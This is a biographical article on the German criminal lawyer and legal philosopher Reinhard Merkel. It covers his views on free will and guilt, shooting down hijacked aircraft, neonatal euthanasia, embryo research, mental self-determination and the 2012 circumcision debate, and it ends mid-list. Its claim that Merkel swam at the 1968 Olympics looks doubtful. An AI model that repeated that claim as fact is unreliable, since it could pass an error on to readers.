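# Reinhard Merkel: criminal lawyer, legal philosopher and member of the German Ethics Council

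## Education, newspaper work and university career

Reinhard Merkel (born 12 April 1950) is a German legal philosopher and scholar of criminal law. He held the chair in both subjects at the University of Hamburg from 2000 to 2015 and is now professor emeritus there. From 2012 to 2020 he sat on the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent expert body that advises the German government and parliament on ethical questions, chiefly in the life sciences. Outside the universities he is best known for his positions on contested questions: whether people can deserve punishment if they lack free will, whether the state may shoot down a hijacked airliner, what doctors and researchers may do with embryos and severely ill newborns, whether parents may have a son circumcised, and whether Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He has argued these positions in scholarly books and in newspapers,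 and he worked for a newspaper before he had a doctorate.

### Munich and *Die Zeit*

Merkel comes from Hof in northern Bavaria and, at eighteen, finished sixth in the 400 metres individual medley at the 1968 Olympics. He studied law at Bochum, Heidelberg and Munich, and philosophy and literature at Munich, according to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Reinhard Merkel, Dr. iur.* In Munich he passed both German state law examinations, the first at the end of his university course and the second after practical training in courts and law offices. Passing both qualified him to become a judge, but he went into research, working in Munich at a philosophy institute and at a Max Planck institute for foreign and international social law.

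From 1988 to 1990 he was an editor at the national weekly *Die Zeit*. He worked on its Feuilleton, the section for arts, books and intellectual debate, according to the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Merkel, Reinhard*. In 1991 he won the Jean Améry Prize for essay writing, named after an Austrian-born Auschwitz survivor who wrote essays on torture, exile and suicide. In the same year Merkel and R. Wittmann published a collection on *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay on how states might end war.

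He did not complete his doctorate, at Munich, until 1993, when he was in his early forties. This was late for a future German law professor, and his dissertation topic was also unusual.

### The thesis on Karl Kraus

Karl Kraus (1874–1936) was a Viennese satirist who founded the magazine *Die Fackel* ("The Torch") in 1899 and wrote it alone for most of its run. The courts were a favourite target. His essay collection *Sittlichkeit und Kriminalität* ("Morality and Criminality", 1908) attacked judges and newspapers in Vienna for exposing people's private sexual lives through criminal trials. He was also a keen litigant. Knüchel (2022), in *Die rechtlichen Auseinandersetzungen Karl Kraus' mit Alfred Staackmann und Lothar Rübelt*, describes more than two hundred legal files from the office of the lawyer Oskar Samek, who worked with and for Kraus from 1922.

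Merkel submitted his thesis in the winter semester of 1992/93. Nomos, a specialist publisher in law and social science, published it in 1994 as *Strafrecht und Satire im Werk von Karl Kraus* ("Criminal Law and Satire in the Work of Karl Kraus"). The book runs to 615 pages, including a bibliography of more than fifty. Four years later Suhrkamp, whose academic paperbacks are widely read by German humanities students, reissued it in its pocket series. Few law dissertations are reissued this way, which suggests that Suhrkamp expected it to find readers well beyond the law faculties.

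The subject also let Merkel use all three disciplines he had studied. A critic can read Kraus's court pieces as literature, but to judge whether Kraus was right about a verdict, the critic must know what the law required and have a view on what it should have required.

### Habilitation and the Hamburg chair

To become a professor in Germany, a candidate has traditionally needed a Habilitation, a second, larger thesis after the doctorate, which a faculty examines before granting the right to teach a subject independently. Merkel completed his at Frankfurt in 1997. It became *Früheuthanasie* (2001), a 698-page book on the ethics and criminal law of doctors' life-and-death decisions in the care of newborns. The catalogue of Germany's national library dates the thesis to 2000, but 1997 fits the rest of his career better, because he held professorships elsewhere before moving to Hamburg in April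 2000.

Merkel was a professor at Bielefeld and Rostock before he took up his Hamburg chair in April 2000, as the CV in the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg Greifswald's *Interventionen ins Ich und das Recht auf mentale Selbstbestimmung* shows. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's German text mentions only "calls" from Bielefeld, Rostock and Hamburg. A call (*Ruf*) is a German university's formal offer of a chair (*Lehrstuhl*), a full professorship with responsibility for a field and usually its own staff. Because a candidate may decline a call, the foundation's text does not establish that Merkel worked at Bielefeld or Rostock. It is still compatible with the CV, since it also lists Hamburg as a call, and Merkel accepted that one.

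He started at Hamburg in the month he turned fifty and stayed for fifteen years. Much of his work there concerned the General Part of criminal law, which contains the rules that apply to all offences, such as those on causation, omission, justification and guilt.

Its backbone is a test in three steps. Before a German court may punish anyone, it asks:

1. Does the act match the legal definition of an offence?
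2. Is the act unlawful, or does something justify it, for example self-defence or valid consent?
3. Is the person guilty, in the sense that the court can personally blame them for the act?

Anyone who deliberately smashes another person's car window commits an act that matches the offence of criminal damage, so the answer to the first question is yes. If they did it to save a baby locked in the car on a hot day, and nobody could find the driver, the rescue justifies the damage. The act is then lawful, and the court never reaches the third question, which concerns guilt. If a bored twelve-year-old broke the window, nothing justifies the damage and the act is unlawful, but the court cannot punish the child because children under fourteen cannot bear guilt under German law.

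Neither the rescuer nor the child goes to prison, but the second and third questions are different. The rescuer was allowed to break the window, and the car's owner had no right to interfere. The owner could have stopped the child, who was not allowed to break it. Lawyers therefore care whether someone escapes punishment because the act was permitted or only because nobody can fairly blame them for it.

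### Berlin: bringing philosophers into criminal law

Merkel spent the academic year 2008/09 as a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, which frees scholars from teaching for a year to work on a project of their own. His project followed the three steps almost exactly. Its title listed the prerequisites for prohibiting human behaviour, the principles of justification, and the requirements and limits of personal culpability. He aimed to develop a systematic philosophy of the General Part.

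The project description for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin lists problems that both lawyers and philosophers debate: what counts as an action, how doing differs from letting happen, what causation is, when the consequences of an act can be attributed to the person who acted, how far the state may use force, and how a mental event such as a decision can move a body. Merkel saw no productive exchange between the two professions on these problems at the time and wanted to start one.

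On 3 February 2009, Merkel gave the institute a lecture on personal identity. Philosophers since John Locke, in 1690, have asked whether someone remains the same person over the years because of a continuing body, a continuing psychology, some mixture of the two, or something else. Merkel argued that criminal law assumes that the person who acted and the person who later answers for the act are the same. He thought this assumption false or at least implausible in some settings, and he knew of no systematic treatment of the problem by German courts or scholars. A prisoner with advanced dementia could illustrate the problem, since the prisoner has the body that committed the crime decades ago but may retain little of the mind that planned it.

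Merkel outlined four of the main theories of identity without trying to settle the metaphysics. He then used four typical problems of criminal law, mostly with invented cases, to show that the answer to each depends on a question about identity. He concluded that no single theory works for all of them and that lawyers need different conceptions of identity for different problems. This is practical, but a court that may choose among theories could choose the one that yields the verdict it already prefers, so the approach depends on the reasons for matching a given theory to a given problem. Merkel meant the lecture to start a discussion of this among criminal lawyers, and he said that it could succeed only if philosophers joined in.

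The year before, he had published *Willensfreiheit und rechtliche Schuld*, a short book on free will and guilt. It appeared on a list of the "Legal Books of the Year 2008". Merkel has been a member of the Leopoldina since January 2011 and belongs to its section for the philosophy of science. The Leopoldina was founded in 1652 and has been Germany's national academy of sciences since 2008. Its members are mostly natural scientists and physicians.

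### Greifswald: the law and the brain

He held his second fellowship at the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg in Greifswald from October 2013 to September 2014. By then he had been writing about neuroscience for some years. *Intervening in the Brain* (2007), which he wrote with physicians and other scholars, deals with treatments and devices that alter the mind by acting on the brain. His Greifswald project had four parts: free will, brain scans as evidence, the enhancement of healthy brains, and a new basic right.

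In his report to the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg Greifswald, Merkel discussed the use of brain scans in criminal proceedings. Researchers can draw limited conclusions about a person's mental state from a scan made while that person answers questions or performs a task, and a court might want to use this to detect lies or to tell true memories from false ones. Merkel found no good reason to exclude such methods altogether. He would admit them, under narrow conditions, when they help to clear a defendant, but forbid them as proof of guilt, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which he considered scans unfit to supply, whereas a defendant needs only to raise a doubt.

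He went further on preventive detention, under which Germany can keep dangerous offenders locked up after they have served their sentences. Psychiatrists must predict whether such a person will offend again. Merkel suggested that the constitution may one day oblige the state to offer these detainees a scan that could count in their favour, since they otherwise face confinement without a fixed end. In 2014 he thought scans could already usefully supplement psychiatrists' forecasts for tendencies to paedophilia and severe psychopathy. That was optimistic, because brain-imaging studies usually find average differences between groups, which may not hold for the individual at a detention hearing.

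The part on enhancement ended with four demands on lawmakers. They should protect people with brain implants from hackers, regulate the growing trade in brain-stimulating gadgets, protect third parties from enhancement against their will, and set some limits even on what adults do to their own brains. The last demand is the hardest to reconcile with a liberal view of the law. One of Merkel's reasons for it was social pressure, because if enough people artificially sharpen their minds, others may have to do the same to keep up, even if they would rather not. He called for moderate bans at most, and only if such effects made them necessary.

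All this rested on his proposal for a right to mental self-determination, a person's right to control their own mind and to be protected from unwanted interference with it. Human rights treaties already protect freedom of thought, but Merkel argued that this right had hardly mattered in practice because everyone assumed that no government could reach a person's thoughts. He thought neuroscience had made that assumption obsolete.

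### Affiliations and the Festschrift

Merkel joined the Ethics Council on the federal government's nomination, and several of his other affiliations also involve law and public controversy. Since 2008 he has belonged to the Hinxton Group, an international consortium on stem cells, ethics and law. He is on the advisory boards of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, which promotes science-based secular humanism and campaigns against religious privilege, and the Institute for Secular Law (Institut für Weltanschauungsrecht), which advocates state neutrality between religions and other worldviews. In 2021, according to Corvinák's *Reinhard Merkel*, he joined the Network for Academic Freedom (Netzwerk Wissenschaftsfreiheit), an association of scholars who believe that political and moral pressure is narrowing what academics can research and say. His two advisory board memberships are relevant background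 to his views on circumcision, though they neither support nor weaken his arguments.

Colleagues published a Festschrift, a collection of essays in his honour, for his seventieth birthday in 2020. *Recht – Philosophie – Literatur* ("Law – Philosophy – Literature") fills two volumes and 1,672 pages, including a seventeen-page list of his publications at the back. Its editors were Jan Christoph Bublitz, Jochen Bung, Anette Grünewald, Dorothea Magnus, Holm Putzke and Jörg Scheinfeld.

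The title fairly describes his range. *Merkel, Reinhard 1950-*, his entry in KrimDok, a criminology database at Tübingen, lists his writings under headings that include assisted dying, organ transplantation, conjoined twins, torture, the Nuremberg trials, Kant and Kraus. Some contributors clearly enjoyed the freedom this range gave them. The philosopher Kurt Bayertz (2020), in *Thomas Dunson und Ethan Edwards im Lichte von Immanuel Kant und Carl Schmitt*, read two of John Wayne's characters, the cattle baron of *Red River* and the avenger of *The Searchers*, alongside Kant and Schmitt, a jurist who defended the Nazi state.

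## Free will, guilt and the hijacked aircraft: his criminal law theory

Merkel went to Berlin in 2008 to get criminal lawyers and philosophers talking about the problems they share. His project description for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin recommends three of his own works, on embryo research, free will and shooting down hijacked aircraft. The short book on free will is about guilt, while the article on hijacked aircraft is about whether a killing can be lawful, which is a different step in the test for a crime.

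### Could the offender have done otherwise?

*Willensfreiheit und rechtliche Schuld* grew out of a lecture Merkel gave in Würzburg in January 2006. In the preface to the second edition (2014), he described it as probably the first sizeable attempt to bring recent philosophical work on free will into German criminal law. He complained that when his colleagues cited a philosopher on the subject, it was usually Kant, whom they mostly paraphrased.

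People normally blame someone for an act only if that person could have done something else. Merkel calls this the principle of alternative possibilities, under which an act is free only if the person could have acted differently or not acted at all. This condition is not sufficient. Someone who picks six winning lottery numbers may tick the boxes freely but does not win freely, because they could not win again at will.

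Section 20 of the German Criminal Code seems to rest on the same idea. Under it, a person acts without guilt if a serious mental disorder leaves them unable, at the time of the act, to see that it is wrong or to act on that insight. By implication, every other offender was able to obey the law at that moment. Merkel doubts that this is true of anyone. His challenge has five premises:

1. Every decision depends on processes in the brain of the person who makes it.
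2. These processes follow natural regularities that nobody can change by an act of will.
3. With exactly the same brain state and surroundings, the offender could therefore not have decided differently.
4. Section 20 requires that a guilty offender could have.
5. If a factual condition of guilt remains in doubt, the court must not convict.

Together they imply that no court may convict anybody.

Merkel compares the mind's dependence on the brain to Xanthippe's widowhood, which begins the moment her husband Socrates dies. Her widowhood depends on his death, but not the reverse. In the same one-sided way, a decision comes about because of events in the brain. Merkel does not claim to know how a brain produces a mind. He regards free will as a philosophical problem that experiments cannot settle, although physics rules out some of the answers. He does not think that neuroscience has refuted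 free will, and he was baffled when some reviewers took him to say it had.

His claim about natural regularities covers only the brain, so it does not require the whole universe to be deterministic. Most physicists now think that some subatomic events happen by chance, and a few famous ones thought this left room for free will. Merkel replies that chance would make matters worse, because a decision that arose at random in someone's brain would be nobody's decision, and a court could hardly blame the person for it.

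A more popular defence in Germany holds that people act for reasons, and that reasons are not causes. Merkel's example is a football referee who blows the whistle for offside. The offside rule explains the whistle, not the air leaving the referee's lungs. Merkel accepts this, and agrees that people often act on carefully considered reasons. But blowing the whistle is also a bodily movement that nerve signals set off, and explaining it by the rule does not change that.

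Offenders may be to blame even if they could not have decided otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued this in 1969 with a thought experiment, which Merkel retells with a car. A driver rolling downhill sees his enemy stagger drunk into the road and deliberately runs him over. Unknown to the driver, a third man has rigged the car to block the brakes and steering if the driver tries to use them. The driver could not have spared the victim, yet he seems fully responsible. Merkel then moves the third man's device into the driver's brain, where it would suppress any impulse to brake before the driver noticed it. The driver still seems responsible, because the device never has to intervene.

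Merkel takes this to show that people who act on their own will are not excused just because an alternative was blocked. The example does not show whether the driver could have begun to form a different will, which is what determinism puts in doubt. Frankfurt later proposed that a will is a person's own if that person endorses it on reflection. Merkel responds with the example of a surgeon who secretly rewires a kind patient's brain to make him vicious. The patient now endorses all his misdeeds, but only because the surgeon made him that way, and Merkel thinks it would be unacceptable to hold him responsible. Merkel then asks what difference it makes, from the patient's point of view, whether a surgeon or nature wired his brain for wickedness.

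A real case gives the question more weight. In 2000 a forty-year-old American teacher with no criminal record developed paedophile urges, began collecting child pornography and harassed his stepdaughter. He found his own behaviour unacceptable but could not stop, even in a treatment programme that would have spared him prison. The day before his sentence was due to start, he went to a clinic with headaches, and doctors found an egg-sized tumour in a brain region that helps control impulses. Surgeons removed it and the urges disappeared. Within a year the tumour and the urges had returned, and a second operation ended them again.

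The tumour had caused the urges by disordering the tissue around it. Merkel sees no difference in principle between this disorder and one that produces the same urges in a brain without a tumour, yet he expects courts to excuse the teacher and convict nearly all offenders of the second kind. The case is strong evidence that damage can weaken self-control, but weaker evidence about ordinary offenders, since a tax evader with a healthy brain may control every other impulse. Merkel answers that the brain produces both this control and its failure on the day of the offence.

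Many German criminal lawyers say that nobody can prove or disprove free will. One of them, Thomas Hillenkamp, concluded that parliament could therefore assume it. Merkel disagrees, because the rule that doubt favours the accused has constitutional rank and binds parliament too. He imagines a clause under which courts treat defendants as sane even when they may be mentally ill. Such a clause would be unconstitutional, and he asks why it should be constitutional to assume that defendants could have acted otherwise.

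The fact that offenders feel free when they act does not show that they are. In one German case, a driver who killed a pedestrian during an epileptic seizure believed that he had been acting throughout, but the court knew that he had not been acting at all. Merkel thinks it inconsistent to rely on science when it shows that someone was unfree, but on the person's own feeling when it suggests that they were free.

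### Why the law may still punish

Merkel concedes that there are no good reasons to believe that a normal offender could have decided otherwise at the decisive moment. He still defends punishment, starting from the purpose of criminal law. If a man is about to smash his own car with a sledgehammer and sees an enemy coming to smash it too, he may fend off the enemy by force and then wreck the car himself. Merkel concludes that the law protects the rule against damaging other people's property more than the car itself.

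An offence damages such a rule, because the rule is supposed to hold for everyone and has just been broken. If the state ignored breaches, the rule would erode. Punishment publicly restores it. Therapy or secure confinement could not do this, however humane and effective, because they address only future offences and not the one already committed. A person who has been rudely shoved wants an apology as well as a promise that it will not happen again. Merkel takes this point from the British philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that resentment and similar reactions are a basic part of human relationships, even if determinism is true. Merkel argues that law-abiding citizens will regard a broken rule as restored only if the offender is punished.

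Useful punishment is not necessarily fair. To show that it can be, Merkel imagines a philosopher who employs a manager in his counselling practice. The manager keeps embezzling small sums despite warnings. The philosopher is a determinist and believes that the manager cannot help it. He also knows that dismissal will probably push the manager's family into poverty. Merkel holds that the philosopher may dismiss him anyway, because he has a legitimate interest to defend and no other way to defend it. A burden can therefore be fair even if the person who bears it does not, strictly speaking, deserve it. Merkel adds that the state may punish only if no reasonable and less burdensome means would restore the rule.

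Courts still need a way to tell the guilty from the mentally ill. Merkel adopts a criterion from the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin, *normative Ansprechbarkeit*, which roughly means that the law's demands can influence a person's motives. Someone with this capacity who ignores the law is guilty, but someone who lacks it altogether is not, because it would be pointless to прohibit them from doing anything.

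Merkel admitted that the book left the criterion vague. He developed it further in Greifswald, and in his report to the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg there he compares it to the fragility of glass. A glass that survives a fall was still fragile as it fell. Likewise, when the golfer Tiger Woods misses a five-metre putt of a kind he has holed a thousand times, he still has the ability to hole it, although he could not have avoided that miss under exactly those conditions. In the same sense, an offender can have the ability to obey the law and still be unable to avoid the offence.

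In the book, however, Merkel had warned that such a reading creates a problem of justice. He imagined a man who passes up every opportunity to commit a robbery for forty years and then commits one. The forty years prove a general ability to resist, but not that he could have resisted this time. In his later account, Merkel accepts that gap, calling it a "dark remainder" of state punishment that he thinks no theory can close.

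The criminal lawyer Tonio Walter (2008) reviewed the book in *Die Zeit* under the title *Strafe ohne Schuld?* ("Punishment without guilt?"). The title fits an objection lawyers have long raised against such theories. If the state keeps its rules intact by punishing people who could not have acted otherwise, it uses them as mere instruments and violates their human dignity. Merkel replies that the offender is no more an instrument of society than the embezzling manager is an instrument of his employer's finances. He admits that his justification is utilitarian. He says such reasons cannot normally justify serious intrusions on a person's rights within the legal order, but can within narrow limits when the existence of the whole order is at stake, as he believes it is with punishment.

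The reply is only partly convincing. The philosopher stops paying an employee who steals from him, and he could do that without blaming the employee. A criminal court condemns the offender and makes him suffer for what he did, so the example supports self-protection better than blame. The argument also depends on the claim that the public would accept nothing milder. Merkel calls this almost certain under present conditions, but he admits that he is assuming it. If citizens came to accept a system of treatment and compensation, the state would, by his own reasoning, have to stop punishing. He ends the book with a remark by the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch that a good criminal lawyer must have a bad conscience.

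### When may the state kill?

In 2004 the German parliament allowed the state to kill the passengers of a hijacked aircraft, even though they, unlike offenders, had done nothing wrong. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it against human lives and force was the only way to avert the danger. The forces first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could give the order.

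The lawyer and liberal politician Burkhard Hirsch brought a constitutional complaint with five others, one of them an airline captain. Parliament argued that the state violates human dignity only if it denies that people count as persons, and that the law did not do this. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in February 2006. It held that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as objects by using their deaths to save others, even though their situation might be hopeless anyway. It added that the people giving the order would often lack a full picture of what was happening on board. The Court did not object on these grounds to force aimed solely at the attackers.

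The constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee objected that the Court had considered the dignity of only one group, when the people on the ground had dignity too. He said the judgment assured hijackers of safe passage and forced the state to stand by. His objection is serious, because the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground. But the judgment depends on the difference between killing someone and failing to save them.

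The Bundesverfassungsgericht expressly left open how criminal law should judge a minister or pilot who shot down a hijacked aircraft anyway. The usual justifications do not fit well. Self-defence justifies killing the hijackers but not the passengers, who are attacking nobody. Necessity can justify harm to uninvolved people if the interest saved substantially outweighs the interest harmed, but German courts and most scholars refuse to weigh lives against lives. Many scholars would instead excuse the pilot, which means the killing would remain unlawful but the pilot would bear no guilt. That may be fair to the pilot, but a government cannot base a statute on it, because a statute that authorises an act makes it lawful.

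Merkel discussed the problem of the hijacked aircraft in *§ 14 Abs. 3 Luftsicherheitsgesetz*, a 2007 article in the *Juristenzeitung* about when and why the state may kill, and which principles are suitable for answering that question. The theologian Gerhard Beestermöller, deputy director of an institute for theology and peace, turned to Merkel's argument when he asked what could be wrong with sacrificing people who are beyond rescue to save others, which many would regard as common sense.

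In his book on free will, published a year after the article, Merkel holds that utilitarian reasons can justify serious intrusions only when the whole legal order is at stake. By that rule, saving a larger number of people on the ground would not be enough to justify killing the passengers. At most, an attack that threatened the existence of the state might justify it. Merkel wrote the rule to defend punishment, so it is only indirect evidence of his view on aircraft. His fairness argument for punishment would not help the government either, because it relies on the manager's own misconduct.

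### Identity and interference with the mind

Guilt presupposes that the defendant is the same person as the offender, and Merkel examined this assumption in his Berlin lecture of February 2009. He introduced the problem to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin with questions that sound silly at first. Is he the person he was yesterday, or thirty years ago? Is he the same as the embryo he developed from, and would he still be himself in a coma? The case of the American teacher illustrates the legal problem. His body was the same before and after the operations, but the urges behind his offences came and went with the tumour. He would be one person throughout under a theory that emphasises the body, but perhaps not under one based on character. A judge could not decide from either theory alone whether he should still serve his sentence.

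Merkel had written in the book that even if his will were determined, he would still care a great deal that it came from something in himself, such as his own brain, and not from the will of other people. This addresses why his doubts about free will may seem to conflict with his proposed right to mental self-determination. If brain processes settle every decision anyway, it is not obvious what a person loses when someone else tampers with them. Merkel cites the American philosopher John Dewey, who observed that people have fought for many kinds of liberty but never for metaphysical freedom of the will.

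He developed the right with Jan Christoph Bublitz, who later co-edited his Festschrift, in the article "Crimes Against Minds" (2014). Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, call the article seminal and explain the idea by comparing it with bodily integrity. A doctor who treats a patient without valid consent may commit an assault, and some legal scholars want the law to protect the mind in a similar way against certain kinds of interference without consent. The right has to be limited to certain kinds because teachers, advertisers and friends constantly change other people's minds, usually without their consent.

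Merkel's clearest example of what the law should forbid is hacking brain implants, which could alter a person's character and behaviour. In 2014 he told the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg Greifswald that this was still partly science fiction, but that scientists had largely worked out its basis. He wanted states to extend the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime to cover such attacks, which it did not yet do. By then, 44 states had ratified the convention.

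The book on free will gives a harmless example of enhancement without consent, in which a surgeon secretly turns a keen sportsman into an enthusiastic art collector. The patient is delighted and no longer understands his old passion, but Merkel denies that the new one is an autonomous choice. By that reasoning, a victim's later approval would not make up for the missing consent.

Merkel favored limits on voluntary enhancement not only because of social pressure but also because he worried that it would distribute opportunities unfairly and that some personal qualities would lose their value once people could buy them. Mental self-determination alone cannot justify such limits, because they restrict what people do to their own minds. He also argued that the law, which has protected the peace of the home for more than 150 years, should now protect the peace of the mind from outside interference.

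## Embryos, newborns and circumcision: bioethics and the Ethics Council

The right to mental self-determination that Merkel argues for depends on consent. His best-known work in bioethics concerns severely ill newborns, embryos in laboratories, and infant boys whose parents want them circumcised, none of whom can consent. He had written books about newborns and embryos long before he joined the Ethics Council, which took up circumcision within months of his arrival.

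### Two books on the beginning of life

*Früheuthanasie* (2001) examines when doctors may let a severely ill newborn die, or even kill it, to spare it suffering. An adult can refuse treatment, and doctors can consider what an unconscious adult would have wanted. Neither approach works for a newborn, who has never had any wishes about treatment.

Merkel therefore turns to necessity, a defence that is problematic in the case of the hijacked aircraft because it would weigh some people's lives against others'. In the newborn's case, the competing interests in living and in not suffering belong to the same child. If the suffering clearly outweighs anything that further life can offer the child, Merkel considers it lawful to end treatment and, in extreme cases, even to kill. Doctors may already give a dying patient painkillers that shorten life, and he sees no decisive difference between that and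 killing for the same purpose.

The chief objection is that someone else has to weigh the infant's interests. Healthy adults may think a disabled life worse than the people who live it do, and the infant cannot correct them. This is more than a theoretical worry in Germany, where the Nazi state murdered thousands of disabled children and called it euthanasia. Merkel counts only the child's own interests, which rules out killing to relieve parents or save money, but his argument does not protect the child from adults who honestly misjudge those interests.

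*Forschungsobjekt Embryo* ("The Embryo as an Object of Research") appeared in 2002, the year the German parliament allowed scientists to import embryonic stem cells under strict conditions, but destroying embryos for research remained a crime. In the book, Merkel asks whether an embryo a few days old has a right to life and human dignity that forbids such research.

Merkel's legal argument starts from German abortion law. An abortion in the first twelve weeks, after counselling, is officially unlawful but goes unpunished. The state also ensures that clinics offer such abortions and forbids anyone to use force to defend the embryo. Merkel concludes that the law does not treat the embryo as having a right to life, despite what judges say.

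In his ethical argument, Merkel finds none of the usual reasons for giving embryos full rights sufficient: that they belong to the human species, develop without a sharp break, are identical with the later person, and have the potential to become one. An early embryo has never experienced anything, so in his view it cannot be wronged in the way that rights are meant to prevent. He argues that people owe it a weaker protection, out of solidarity with what it could become, and that important research can outweigh this.

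Many critics reply that pregnancy is a special case because an embryo in a dish places no physical burden on anyone, so parliament can consistently tolerate abortion and still forbid embryo research. This explains why the state does not punish the woman, but it explains less well why the state helps to provide the abortion if the embryo has the same right to life as a child. A newborn, by contrast, can certainly feel pain, and that became central to the argument about circumcision.

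### Joining the Council

The president of the German parliament appoints the Council's 26 members for four-year terms. Parliament proposes half and the federal government the other half. Members may serve at most two terms and may not sit in a parliament or government, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*. The government proposed Merkel, who became one of thirteen new members in April 2012. His second term began in 2016 and ended in April 2020.

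When Merkel joined the Ethics Council, he said he wanted to take part because he was interested in the unsolved basic questions raised by biomedicine, and in how far ethics is independent of politics and how far law is independent of ethics, which soon became practical questions.

### The Cologne judgment

A doctor in Cologne circumcised a four-year-old boy at the request of his Muslim parents. The boy bled afterwards, and prosecutors charged the doctor. On 7 May 2012 the city's regional court held that the religious circumcision of a boy too young to consent is bodily injury, and that the parents' consent does not justify it. It still acquitted the doctor, because the law was so unclear that he could not have known he was breaking it.

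The judgment did not bind other courts, but it left doctors and ritual circumcisers open to prosecution. In Hof, Merkel's home town, a doctor reported a rabbi to the authorities. Some praised the judgment as a breakthrough for children's rights, while others called it the worst attack on Jews since the Holocaust. On 19 July parliament asked the government to draft a bill allowing medically proper circumcision without unnecessary pain.

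The Council debated religious circumcision in public on 23 August. All five speakers had joined the Council that April. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Vorträge und Diskussion zum Thema „Religiöse Beschneidung“* (2012) is a transcript of their talks and the discussion.

### Merkel's argument

Merkel had been asked to speak as a criminal lawyer. He began by explaining that circumcision meets the definition of bodily injury, but that whether it is unlawful depends mainly on the Basic Law, because the state cannot punish something that its other rules allow.

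He first ruled out religious freedom as a justification, arguing that no liberty entitles people to intrude directly into someone else's body. He therefore saw nothing for a court to weigh between the parents' religion and the child's body. People may injure others in self-defence, but that is a right for emergencies, not a freedom to do as they wish.

The remaining argument for allowing circumcision was the right of parents to raise their children. Merkel accepted that parents may bring up a son in their religion and regard membership of it as part of his welfare. But they hold this right as trustees, so the child's welfare also limits it. When Merkel was five, his mother secretly told the barber to cut his hair very short, and he came out howling. She was entitled to do that, but German law forbids parents to use violence in bringing up children, and he thought circumcision broke that rule.

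Merkel focused mainly on how serious the operation is. In the slides for his talk, *Zur religiös motivierten frühkindlichen Knabenbeschneidung*, he called circumcision without anaesthesia agonising for a newborn, partly because a baby cannot know that the pain will pass. He considered numbing creams useless and general anaesthesia too dangerous at that age. An injection to block the nerves works better, but he put its failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent. Amputations and deaths are extremely rare, but he argued that the law need not accept even such remote dangers in an operation with no medical purpose.

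Some of Merkel's evidence was weak. He cited an estimate of about 117 deaths a year among newborns in the United States, but said he could not vouch for it. He also showed two recent amputations from Iraqi Kurdistan. Leo Latasch, a Jewish member of the Council who had given about 25,000 anaesthetics, objected that these were examples of surgery in a war zone. Latasch also said that a nerve block fails only when a doctor does it badly, and cited bleeding rates below 0.2 per cent. Another physician on the Council, Thomas Heinemann, doubted that even a proper block guarantees freedom from pain. Merkel's argument does not depend on the worst cases, since nobody denied that newborns feel pain or that the operation permanently removes healthy tissue, but it is harder to show that parents exceed their rights if the usual harm is mild.

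Merkel concluded that infant circumcision was unlawful under existing law, and he defended the Cologne judges for applying it. But he thought the most serious problem was one of legal policy. He said that if an unknown religious community brought the custom to Germany today, the state would ban it at once. But because Germans had murdered the Jews of Europe, he argued, German politicians had a unique duty towards Jewish concerns, which plainly included circumcision. They also had a duty to protect every small child from deliberate injury, including the children of Jewish parents. He knew of no common scale for weighing these duties and called the result a kind of emergency in legal policy, with no fully satisfactory solution.

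He expected parliament to pass what amounted to a special law for Jews and Muslims, which he called a fall from grace for a state under the rule of law. He nevertheless suggested conditions for it. Specially trained anaesthetists should numb the child, only people medically qualified for the task should operate, and parents should be told about every risk, including death. Doctors should have to report the most serious complications.

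### The case for parents and religion

Wolfram Höfling, a constitutional lawyer, agreed that parental rights were central but reached the opposite conclusion. He objected to ruling out a freedom before any weighing. If a freedom stops at another person's body, the state never has to justify interfering there, and Höfling wanted the state to justify each restriction.

He also argued that bringing up children always involves power over them. Even making a child stay indoors for two hours restricts the child's liberty. The Basic Law lets parents decide first what is good for their child, because every idea of a good upbringing rests on an idea of a good life, and a neutral state should not choose among these. The state may intervene only against abuse. Höfling would look at how severe an intervention is, whether it closes off the child's future, whether it humiliates the child, and whether it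 belongs to a serious plan of upbringing. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse their child a life-saving treatment go too far, and parents who want their child's tongue pierced on a whim probably do too. Circumcision is acceptable by these criteria, he argued, since hundreds of millions of circumcised men lead normal lives.

Other members thought that Merkel had focused too narrowly on the body. Ilhan Ilkilic, a Muslim physician and philosopher, warned that an uncircumcised boy could face exclusion in his own community, and that a ban would drive families to have the circumcision done abroad or in secret. Latasch explained that Jewish law requires circumcision on the eighth day after birth, even when that day is Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the year. A rabbi can refuse an uncircumcised boy his bar mitzvah at thirteen. If the state makes parents wait until their son is an adult, he therefore misses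 part of a Jewish childhood that he cannot have later.

The theologian Daniel Bogner (2012) made a similar point about the Cologne judgment in *Beschneidungs-Gesetz*. Courts often have to limit religious freedom, but he thought the judges had set it aside altogether by forbidding a practice that, at least in Judaism, determines membership and passes on the religion. He saw no need to declare an emergency in legal policy, because the ordinary weighing of rights could lead to the same result as the government's bill.

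The Protestant theologian Wolfgang Huber reminded the Council that minorities had fought for religious freedom so that they could live differently from the majority. He concluded that respect for it should be more than a concession to German history. Latasch did not want such a concession either, and wanted the same rules for Jews, Muslims and Merkel's unknown community.

This exposes a difficulty in Merkel's position. He had excluded the reason that believers give and then considered their interests because of German guilt, which does little for Muslims. Merkel answered that he shared the discomfort about special treatment and was only describing parliament's motives. He answered the point about millions of healthy men by saying that an act need not harm everyone to be forbidden, because an intolerable risk is enough. He is right, but this leaves open who decides what is tolerable, and Höfling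 makes a strong case for leaving much of that decision to parents.

### The Council's standards and the new law

The members did not settle these differences. They did agree unanimously, Merkel included, that the law should set standards for circumcising boys for religious or ideological reasons. The German Ethics Council's *Ethics Council recommends legal and professional standards for circumcision* lists four minimum requirements:

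1. The people with custody of the boy receive full information and consent.
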